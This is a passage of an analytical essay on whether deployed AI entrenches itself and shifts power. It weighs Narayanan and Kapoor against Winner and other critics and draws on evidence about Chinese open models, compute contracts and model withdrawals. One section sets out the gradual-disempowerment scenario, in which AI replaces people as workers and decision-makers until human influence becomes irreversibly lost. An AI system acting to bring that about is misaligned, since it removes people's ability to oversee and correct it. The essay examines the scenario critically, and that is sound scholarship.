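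Narayanan and Kapoor do not fully hold the neutrality thesis either. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they object to some designs because of whom they put in charge. They describe a chain of control from governments and model developers down to the businesses that deploy AI and the people who use it. Designers with what they call a "nonproliferation mindset" place control as high in that chain as possible. These designers might stop other developers from modifying a model, or give a chatbot access to a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor think these choices concentrate power and make AI harder to control in the long run. Winner could have made the same objection, since it concerns the authority a design gives some people over others.

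The optimists share the constructivists' belief that people could have made a technology differently. If the optimists are wrong about where choices matter, their mistake is mostly one that constructivists warned against.

### What the optimists say about power and lock-in

The critic's argument rests mainly on the claim that the optimists have no adequate account of how deployed AI narrows choices or shifts power. Several passages in the original essay support this claim. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the large social risks of AI to the people and organizations that use it for selfish ends, and treat AI itself as only "an amplifier of existing instabilities". An amplifier strengthens the existing actors, but a technology can also remove some of them, as the tomato harvester removed most of the growers, if Winner was right about it.

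They also define power in a way that hides differences in power between people. To show that people need not fear a superior intelligence, they shift attention from intelligence to power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", and trace how technology has increased humanity's power over thousands of years. This measure is sensible for asking whether machines will overpower people in general, but Winner was asking about the power of some people over others. Humanity's total power can grow while most people lose influence over their employers and governments.

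In a third passage, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that people will always be tempted to let AI carry out whole tasks without human oversight, but they expect the resulting risks to act as "a natural check against ceding too much control". They argue that badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation should also help to keep people in charge.

That check works on mistakes that cost the company money, but not on a system that makes few mistakes and gives one manager or supplier control over everybody else. Companies may even accept worse results to gain control, as Winner thought McCormick did with his moulding machines.

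Other passages count against the critic. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, risks such as concentrated power and entrenched bias are far more important than catastrophic ones. They also describe at least three ways that using AI can limit people's later choices.

If an organization has a person approve every decision an AI system makes, it loses much of the benefit of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the reviewer will start approving decisions without checking them, or that the organization will lose out to a less careful competitor. They therefore recommend audits and monitoring that calls in a person only when something looks wrong. On their account, competition takes away an option that people might have preferred.

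Narayanan and Kapoor also say that many of the deals that let AI companies use journalism are exploitative, because news publishers can't bargain collectively and the companies are much stronger. They suggest compulsory negotiation under a regulator. Their account of these deals is close to Klein and Kleinman's analysis, in which a concentrated industry dictates terms to customers or suppliers who have no common organization.

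The third concerns government. Tax and welfare rules are so complicated that people already ask chatbots about them, while public agencies hold back from using chatbots because they fear mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if agencies wait too long, private companies may carry out basic government functions with less accountability. An agency could then lose control of a service without deciding to give it up.

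The optimists do, then, discuss lock-in and power, but they don't connect these observations to their main claim. They never estimate how many of the "points of leverage" will remain after competition has removed human review, or after people have come to rely on a private service. Their warning that rules might "prematurely freeze" business models is about lock-in by regulation rather than by AI. They recognize that regulators may act too late, and that slow regulation is a problem even if adoption does not speed up. But they say little about how people's growing reliance on a system can make a late rule harder to impose.

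They also explicitly leave military AI out of their essay because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. This is reasonable for one essay, but Winner's clearest case of a technology that requires a particular kind of authority was a weapon. On balance, the critic can fairly call their account inadequate.

### Which of Winner's complaints apply to them

Winner's complaint that constructivists neglected consequences does not easily apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who write almost entirely about consequences. They discuss jobs, accidents, fraud, journalism and public services, and they want governments to collect much better evidence about how people use AI and what goes wrong. A critic could say only that they neglect one kind of consequence, which is how using AI now affects the options available later.

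They also judge, calling some business practices exploitative and recommending that governments redistribute AI's benefits. But they adopt a principle that may make strong judgements hard to act on. They want policymakers to prefer measures that people with many different values can accept, and to avoid restrictions on freedom that some could reasonably reject, because people disagree deeply about AI. This is a respectable principle in a liberal democracy, but a company usually needs no such agreement to deploy a system. If restrictions have to meet a high standard of justification and deployment does not, the principle will tend to protect whatever companies have already deployed, including systems that restrict other people's freedom.

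Winner's complaint about missing groups applies better. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* attributes leverage to "us", by which it means individuals, organizations, institutions and policymakers. Those categories cover everybody, so they conceal large differences in leverage. When a landlord uses software to screen tenants, the landlord decides whether to buy it and which score is good enough. An applicant can perhaps complain or sue, but usually can't choose a different system. Narayanan and Kapoor know this well, because their earlier review of statistical prediction was about decisions that officials and companies make about other people, but they don't apply it to their claim about leverage. That claim would be more accurate if it named who has leverage over each use.

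The complaint about deeper causes applies in part. Narayanan and Kapoor do look beyond individual choices. They say their concern is with "the current path of capitalism", and they explain why companies cut corners on safety when they can make somebody else bear the consequences. They recommend rules but leave mostly unexplained why governments that depend on the same companies for growth and tax revenue would impose them. Jedlička describes a possible coalition of AI companies, their employees and the many firms that supply or rely on them, all with a reason to keep the industry growing. Such a coalition would be one of the institutions that respond to AI, and probably one of the best organized.

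### Why leverage may shrink after deployment

Winner thought people had the most choice when they first introduced a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor tell them to concentrate on deployment, which begins at that moment for any particular hospital or school, so their advice partly agrees with his. But deployment also includes the years that follow, and a system becomes harder to change once people start to rely on it.

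Suppose a hospital buys software to read scans and keeps its radiologists to check the results. If the software proves unreliable in the first year, the hospital can cancel the contract and return to its old routine. Ten years later, it may have stopped replacing radiologists who retire, set up its records system to rely on the software's output, and spent the savings on something else. The regulator still has the legal power to ban the software, but a ban would now leave nobody to read the scans. The supplier knows that the regulator will probably ask for improvements instead.

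In this example, the laws and people's belief in safety are unchanged. The regulator has as many points of leverage as before, but using the most powerful one would now cause much more disruption. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest example, the self-driving car company Cruise, involved a technology at the beginning of this process. When Cruise lost its licence, its passengers could take a taxi, a bus or their own car. A city that had sold its buses because nearly everyone used driverless taxis would find it harder to revoke a company's licence.

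The first decision to deploy may also be less free than the word "leverage" suggests. The guide observes that people used to come to a new technology gradually, because computers and internet connections were expensive and improved slowly. A new AI capability can reach users all at once. They then have to decide repeatedly whether to use it, while others tell them they will be left behind if they don't. Many still decline, but a law firm whose rivals have adopted AI is deciding under pressure, and nobody yet knows much about the long-term effects, as Collingridge would have expected.

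Narayanan and Kapoor's own safety methods suggest an answer. These include backup components, systems that default to a safe state when they fail, and software whose actions people can reverse. They propose these methods for individual AI systems, but the same idea could apply to institutions. A regulator could require a hospital to keep enough radiologists to manage without the software for a month, much as hospitals keep generators in case of a power cut. This would preserve some leverage. It would also cost money every year and bring no visible benefit in most years, so hospitals under financial pressure would try to avoid it.

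The optimists could also point out that AI is software, and that a business can often switch from one company's model to another's without rebuilding anything. This makes AI different from a bridge or a railway, and it may stop a single supplier from gaining lasting control. But a business that can easily change suppliers may still depend on AI. The hospital could replace its software with a rival product in a week and still be unable to read a scan without AI.

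### Why AI may be as hard to remove as what it replaces

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about speed creates a further difficulty for them, because the forces they expect to slow AI's spread should also slow its removal. Those forces are habits, unwritten knowledge and laws, which all make an established system resist change. Once AI has spread and become part of that system, workers will have habits that involve it, and managers will have designed jobs around it.

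*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI may be extraordinary however slowly it spreads, since slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". This remark also supports a different conclusion, because if the slowness comes from institutions, they will probably be slow to give AI up as well. Electricity followed this pattern in factories, where few owners could have gone back to steam once they had reorganized production around electric motors.

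So the optimists need to explain why embedded AI would be easier to change than the systems it replaced, and there are a few explanations they could give.

They could say that some limits on AI are safeguards that still apply after people have adopted it. The guide makes this point about medicine, where doctors who rely on AI still face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices. Regulators can also add safeguards later, as they did in financial markets that already depended on automated trading. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply.

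That is good evidence that authorities can adjust an established technology, but not that they could have removed it, since automated trading continued. Often an adjustment is enough. If a system for reading scans misses a particular kind of tumour, patients need a better system, not a return to the old method. The difference between adjusting and removing a technology matters when people object to using it at all, as when workers oppose any software that decides whom to dismiss.

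Another possible answer is that people will keep enough skill to take over. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. They borrow an example from Karen Levy's research on truck drivers, who besides driving also inspect their vehicles, protect the freight, make repairs and deal with customers. Much of this work will be hard to automate. But somebody who has spent twenty years looking after the freight in a self-driving truck may not be able to drive the truck through a snowstorm. Supervising a system takes different skills from doing the work without it, and an employer whose workers can only supervise has no real alternative to the system.

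The optimists could also accept that AI will be hard to remove but deny that this is a disaster, since hardly anyone wants to remove electricity from factories. This is a fair reply, because obduracy is harmful only when people have a good reason to want a change. But it makes the original claim less reassuring. If societies will have to live with many of their early decisions about AI, slow diffusion helps only insofar as they use the time to make those decisions well.

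### The opposite mistake

A critic who presses these points too far ends up with technological determinism. It is easy to move from "deployed AI may be hard to change" to "once companies have deployed AI, society must follow where it leads", but anyone who does so is assuming constraints without examining them individually.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the strongest statement of entrenchment. In Jedlička's summary, they expect AI to replace people first as workers and then as economic decision-makers. They also expect AI-generated material to transform culture, where it may exploit human weaknesses, and the state to become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with no working mechanism for democratic participation. The process would be effectively irreversible because people would lose influence over all these systems together. Workers who aren't needed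 can't exert pressure by striking, and a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.

Narayanan and Kapoor count courts, regulators and the public among the sources of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these sources work partly because institutions need people, and that AI could end that need. If they are right, a society could lose its leverage even while every law that provides it remained in force, and there would be no single decision to reverse.

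Kulveit and colleagues have a partial defence against Jedlička's charge of determinism, because they do not say that AI follows a logic of its own. They describe their scenario as "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", and incentives are social. MacKenzie and Wajcman similarly used competition to explain why technology seems to advance by itself. Competing companies have to keep changing their methods to survive, and countries that compete in trade or prepare for war put similar pressure on each other.

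The defence works only if the competition continues unchanged. Someone who assumes that nobody can alter the incentives reaches the determinist's conclusion for a different reason. Competition varies with laws, markets and alliances, and people have often changed all of these. Anyone who proposes a scenario in which every country responds to AI in the same way therefore needs to explain why none of them will succeed in doing something else.

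MacKenzie and Wajcman illustrated the problem with the stirrup, which the historian Lynn White argued had created feudalism. Stirrups let a rider strike hard with a lance without falling off, but training and equipping such riders was expensive, so society reorganized itself to support a class of mounted warriors. The Franks developed feudalism, but Anglo-Saxon England did not have it before the Norman Conquest. To explain the difference, a historian has to look at trade, land and political power as well as the stirrup. Similarly, a critic who claims that AI will take leverage away from citizens has to say under what conditions this will happen and which countries meet them. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to differ considerably because their institutions differ.

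In many cases, governments have also gained control over an industry long after it was established. Narayanan and Kapoor mention American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories, whose owners competed by neglecting safety until regulation made this expensive. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Nuclear power, which Winner feared would erode civil liberties, provoked so much opposition in many countries that it never grew as its supporters had hoped.

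People can also escape an established technology by building a different one. IBM dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers that companies and armed forces used in the 1960s and 1970s. Personal computers came partly from hobbyists who wanted a machine to play with and from radicals who wanted to free computing from corporations and the military. MacKenzie and Wajcman concluded that the result did not simply reflect who had power at the start. A critic in 1970 who correctly described how hard it was for IBM's customers to leave would still have been wrong about how computing would develop.

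Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these reforms depended on conditions that AI would remove. Miners and garment workers could strike because their employers needed them. This is a good answer, and it means that no list of past reforms can refute their argument. But it also means that evidence of ordinary lock-in can't confirm it. A hospital that can't manage without its scan-reading software shows that people depend on AI, whereas their scenario requires institutions to stop depending on people. People could depend heavily on AI while institutions still depend largely on people.

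Overestimating how hard AI will be to undo can also do harm. MacKenzie and Wajcman objected to determinism mainly because it makes people passive, focusing them on "how to adapt to technological change, not on how to shape it". A school board that believes nobody can undo AI has no reason to negotiate a shorter contract or keep its own records. Fear of entrenchment can also drive people to act. If they will lose control once AI spreads, it seems sensible to give a strong central authority control over it now. That may be justified if the danger is great enough. But the authority would itself soon become entrenched, with a budget, and with staff and licensed companies that would lose something if anyone abolished it.

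## Evidence on whether deployed AI narrows later choices

Companies have used generative AI widely for only a few years, so there is little direct evidence on whether they could give it up. The indirect evidence comes from their contracts, how often they change models, and what happened when someone withdrew a model people were using. In each case, the important questions are what a reversal would cost, who would pay for it, and whether the obstacle is the AI itself or the arrangements around it.

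### Chinese models in American products

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned in a joint report on open-weight models that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese AI (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs compared these models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had called that equipment a threat in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay for a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

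In their foreword, the chairs write that replacing products derived from a Chinese model "can take months of work". They describe removing the earlier technologies as taking several years and costing taxpayers billions, and Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, took this to apply to Chinese models too. The difference matters because a company can fit months of work into its normal software upgrades, whereas a cost of billions would probably need another act of Congress.

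According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb, one of the three companies the chairs examined, runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on infrastructure in the United States. One is an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. To replace Qwen, Airbnb would have to choose another model, adapt it to the same work, test it and move traffic to it. But Airbnb would keep its support records and engineers, and it has no commercial agreement with Alibaba to break.

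Finding Chinese models may be harder than replacing them, because a developer can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy. The commentator Wang (2026) gives an example in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, a column about the spread of Chinese models abroad. In March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its programming tool Cursor, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer found out within a day because a line of technical data still contained Kimi's name. A hospital may have no such clue if its software supplier bought part of the product from another supplier.

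The largest cost of giving up a Chinese model may be the price of its replacement. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that open-source models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of comparable ability. At that ratio, a company that spends $1 million a year on an open model would spend about $10 million on a closed one. Switching to an American open model could avoid most of the increase, but the House chairs concluded that none yet offers the price and performance companies want.

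Airbnb could pay for a replacement itself, but small companies might need public money, as the rural carriers did. Companies have little reason to prepare for this. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley interviewed, expects them to ignore security to save money at the start. If so, they keep the savings while their customers share the risk.

Most of what holds these companies to Chinese models lies outside the models. If a competitive American model appeared, nothing in Qwen would prevent Airbnb from adopting it. The artifact does impose one constraint, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. This limits governments, but it protects users, because Alibaba can't switch off Airbnb's copy. The chairs worry that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that China may restrict foreign access to its best models.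 A company could keep running an older version, but it would gradually fall behind its competitors.

The speed of adoption is a reason to doubt that companies are trapped. Wang reports that the legal software company Harvey, the information company Thomson Reuters and Anysphere all moved from American closed models to Chinese open ones in about six months. Companies that can move that fast can probably move back, though they would be less willing to, because the first move saved them money and moving back would cost them money.

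### Long contracts for computing power

The companies that make AI have committed themselves much more firmly than the companies that use it. In November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "substantially all" of this was for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion was due within twelve months of the end of September. Anthropic expected to incur about half the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest by 2045.

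Anthropic's revenue from July to September was about $17 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $67.8 billion, less than the $70.7 billion due over the following year, even before wages and other costs. The company therefore has to keep growing to meet its obligations.

Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computing power, although it pays only as they deliver it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, a little under a quarter of the total at the time, is subject to conditions or termination rights.

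Anthropic has a good reason to sign long contracts, because flexibility is expensive. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it told investors cost significantly more than comparable computing under multi-year ones. Croy had also pointed to the expense of flexibility as a problem with Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that are easy to correct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also said that the company must order computing power years before it knows how much it will need. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay.

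If demand fell, Anthropic's shareholders would bear the cost first, followed by the companies it owes. Contracts are the main obstacle to reversal, and the parties can renegotiate them or a bankruptcy court can cancel them. The data centres would remain, but their owners could rent them to another AI company or use them for other computing. They resemble empty factories more than low bridges, because they limit what their owners can profitably do but don't force anyone else to use them.

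The commitments matter politically because of the interests they create. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, quotes the company's statement that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". A law that sharply reduced the use of AI would threaten Anthropic's ability to pay its debts, even if its executives agreed with the law's purpose. Its suppliers would have the same reason to object. This is a clear case of what Hughes called momentum, since we can name the organizations involved and what they stand to lose. It shows that they have a motive to resist such a law, but it is little evidence of whether they would succeed.

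### How easily customers change models

Anthropic's customers have made few comparable promises. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice.

Customers seem to take advantage of competition. Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leading models, and in a later version of their study they estimated that the price of a given level of ability had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models reached a stable level of use within weeks and that applications commonly used several models at once. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

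Some of this evidence probably exaggerates how easy it is to switch. Fradkin's data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models through a single connection. Developers who expect to change models have more reason than others to use it. Demirer and colleagues also had data from Microsoft's cloud service, and found that most firms concentrated their use on one model. More firms were using several models than before, but the researchers thought these firms were mainly experimenting.

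Evidence about individuals is similarly hard to interpret. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 people and found that the active users among them used an average of 2.83 AI services, which it took as a sign of low switching costs. Some respondents had switched, including 14 of the 45 Claude users, who had moved to it from another main service. But a person who uses two services side by side may still find it hard to give up either, and the respondents knew more about technology than most people.

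A bigger puzzle is that companies have not switched more. The price difference of about 90% ought to attract most of them to open models, but those models' share of use stayed below 30%, according to a passage from the same study quoted by the blogger whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. One explanation is that closed models are better in ways that standard tests don't measure, such as reliability, in which case companies are choosing freely and getting better models for the higher price. Another is that they have built so much around a closed model that switching would cost more than it saved.

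Researchers could test these explanations by comparing companies adopting AI for the first time with similar companies that already use a closed model. If the cost of switching is the main reason, the newcomers should choose open models more often. If quality is the main reason, both groups should choose them at about the same rate.

AI suppliers want to make it harder for customers to leave. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts that can't be cancelled and that require a minimum spend. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes argues that the company needs to become so deeply integrated into its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible. Rolfes is describing a commercial aim, not something Anthropic has achieved. It still matters to the optimists' case, because customers could lose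 some of their freedom to switch through many small decisions that each saved them money.

Frequent switching between suppliers also doesn't show that customers could manage without AI. To find out, researchers would need to observe companies that tried to stop using it or had to.

### When someone withdraws a model

People have occasionally lost a model they relied on. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had become attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026.

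OpenAI could easily satisfy the protest at first because it still had the model and only needed to make it available. The users depended entirely on the company's decision. They couldn't run GPT-4o themselves because OpenAI had never released the weights, and another company's model would not have behaved in quite the same way. Their influence was enough to delay the change by about six months but not to prevent it. If the model had been open-weight, anyone with suitable computers could have kept a copy.

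A government can also withdraw a closed model quickly. According to Wang, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two strongest models. Anthropic could not quickly check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. Financial, medical and software companies lost them without warning. The department lifted the order after 18 days. In return, Anthropic promised to cooperate with government reviews of new models and to report safety risks. The department kept the power to issue another order.

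If Wang's account is right, this is strong evidence against the idea that nobody can remove an AI system once businesses depend on it. The order took effect in a day, and customers who had no part in the decision bore much of the burden. But Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors remained available, so most customers presumably had an alternative. The episode shows that a government can remove a particular model, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a government could remove AI altogether.

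Wang also argues that the order encouraged businesses to adopt open models, which no government or supplier can switch off. This is plausible for later decisions, but it can't explain Anysphere's use of Kimi, since Composer 2 came out three months before the order. Wang gives another reason that fits the timing better. A company that relies on someone else's closed model has to accept any changes the supplier makes to prices and terms, and may have to compete with that supplier. Thomson Reuters' head of technology compared using such a model to renting a house and training one's own to buying it. Still, if governments often use their power over closed models, they may push more businesses towards open models, over which they have less power.

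Other legal powers are less well tested. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, fine companies and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Having these powers doesn't mean the Commission would use them against a model that European banks and hospitals relied on. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This may help officials notice a problem while it is still easy to correct, but somebody else would have to correct it.

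The power to withdraw AI depends heavily on how its makers distribute it, and both closed and open distribution preserve some people's choices by removing other people's. A company or government can reverse the release of a closed model within a day, and users can't keep what they had. Users can keep an open model for as long as they like, so a government that wants to withdraw it has to find every copy.

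### Who gets a say

Company managers, software developers and officials made most of the decisions in these cases. An Airbnb host who needs help can't choose whether Qwen or another model handles the request, and may not know there is a choice. The House chairs observe that most Americans encounter AI every day without knowing it, when a pharmacy sends a message or a bank asks about an unusual purchase. Competition between model makers gives these people no direct influence, because they don't buy the model.

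Workers are in a similar position unless they have an organization or a legal right to take part. A 2021 German law lets works councils, which represent employees within a company, bring in an expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess the use of AI. In the United States, the agreement that ended the 2023 screenwriters' strike barred studios from requiring writers to use AI. Both examples fit Klein and Kleinman's expectations about organized labour.

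The two examples are different kinds of evidence. The German law gives workers a right, which some works councils may never use, or may use without changing anything. The screenwriters won a limit on what employers could do, and they won it before studios had reorganized their work around AI, while the studios still needed writers.

### Whether AI requires central control

Whatever has happened so far, AI might still be inherently political in Winner's sense, and favour central control because of the kind of technology it is. The usual argument is that its need for computing power will put a few companies or governments in charge.

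Kean Birch, a scholar of technology at York University in Canada, applied Winner's distinction to economic arrangements in *Do artefacts have political economy?* (2024), later published as an article, *Do Artifacts Have Political Economy?* (2025). Birch gives advertising technology as an example of the strong version, in which an artifact has an inherent political economy, and AI as an example of the weak version, in which it is only compatible with one. The contrast seems reasonable, because advertisers can't aim different advertisements at different people without collecting information about them, whereas a hospital, a government or a hobbyist can run the same language model for different purposes.

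In *Artificial Intentions*, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) make a stronger claim about AI in government, which they consider inherently political. They argue that its need for data, expertise and infrastructure encourages partnerships between public agencies and private companies. They fear these partnerships will increase the private sector's power and entrench existing inequalities.

Keymolen and van der Haak disagree with Birch less than they seem to. They count a technology as inherently political if it strongly attracts certain conditions, even if it could work without them, which is close to Birch's weak version. An agency that lacks computers and engineers is likely to turn to a large company, but it could also hire its own engineers, share facilities with other agencies or run an open model. How strongly it is drawn to a large company depends partly on how much money it has.

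In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, boyd (2026) describes an attempt with Janet Vertesi, Alex Taylor and Ben Shestakofsky to distinguish the technical systems that people call AI from the economic and political project that sustains them, whose funders and developers seek to preserve networks of power and wealth. The distinction matters because different owners or laws could change AI's centralization if it comes mainly from that project, but not if it comes from the technology.

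The technology accounts for some of it, mainly when companies develop new models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve its customers. Few organizations can afford to develop new models, though many more can run a finished one. But as with Engels's cotton mill, the need for close coordination and a great deal of money to develop a leading model does not settle whether the people in charge have to answer to shareholders, voters or a group of universities.

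The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, has applied George Orwell's contrast between the tank and the musket to the same question. Orwell thought that complicated, expensive weapons strengthen governments and that simple, cheap ones give ordinary people a chance to resist. AI has some features of each. Developing a leading model is complicated and expensive, like building a tank, but once its maker releases the weights, others can copy it far more cheaply than they could copy a tank.

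Open-weight models are therefore good evidence that AI does not require central control over its use, but weaker evidence that control will disperse, because the models still come from a few developers. The House chairs report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and depend on support from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. If that support ended, or the developers stopped releasing their best models, everyone else would have to use older ones.

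Open models may also lead governments to seek more control. The House chairs warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open model for a few thousand dollars. They also report that in the autumn of 2026 an attacker used a tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. They want companies to record the AI components in their products, and they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. These measures are modest compared with the police powers Winner feared plutonium would bring. Some governments might go further after a worse attack, though Narayanan and Kapoor would argue that better defences are safer than concentrating control.

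On this evidence, AI is strongly compatible with central control but does not require it, and developing AI favours central control more than using it does. That could change if the best results came from running thousands of copies of a model at once. Anyone could still download the weights, but only organizations with large data centres could use them to full effect.
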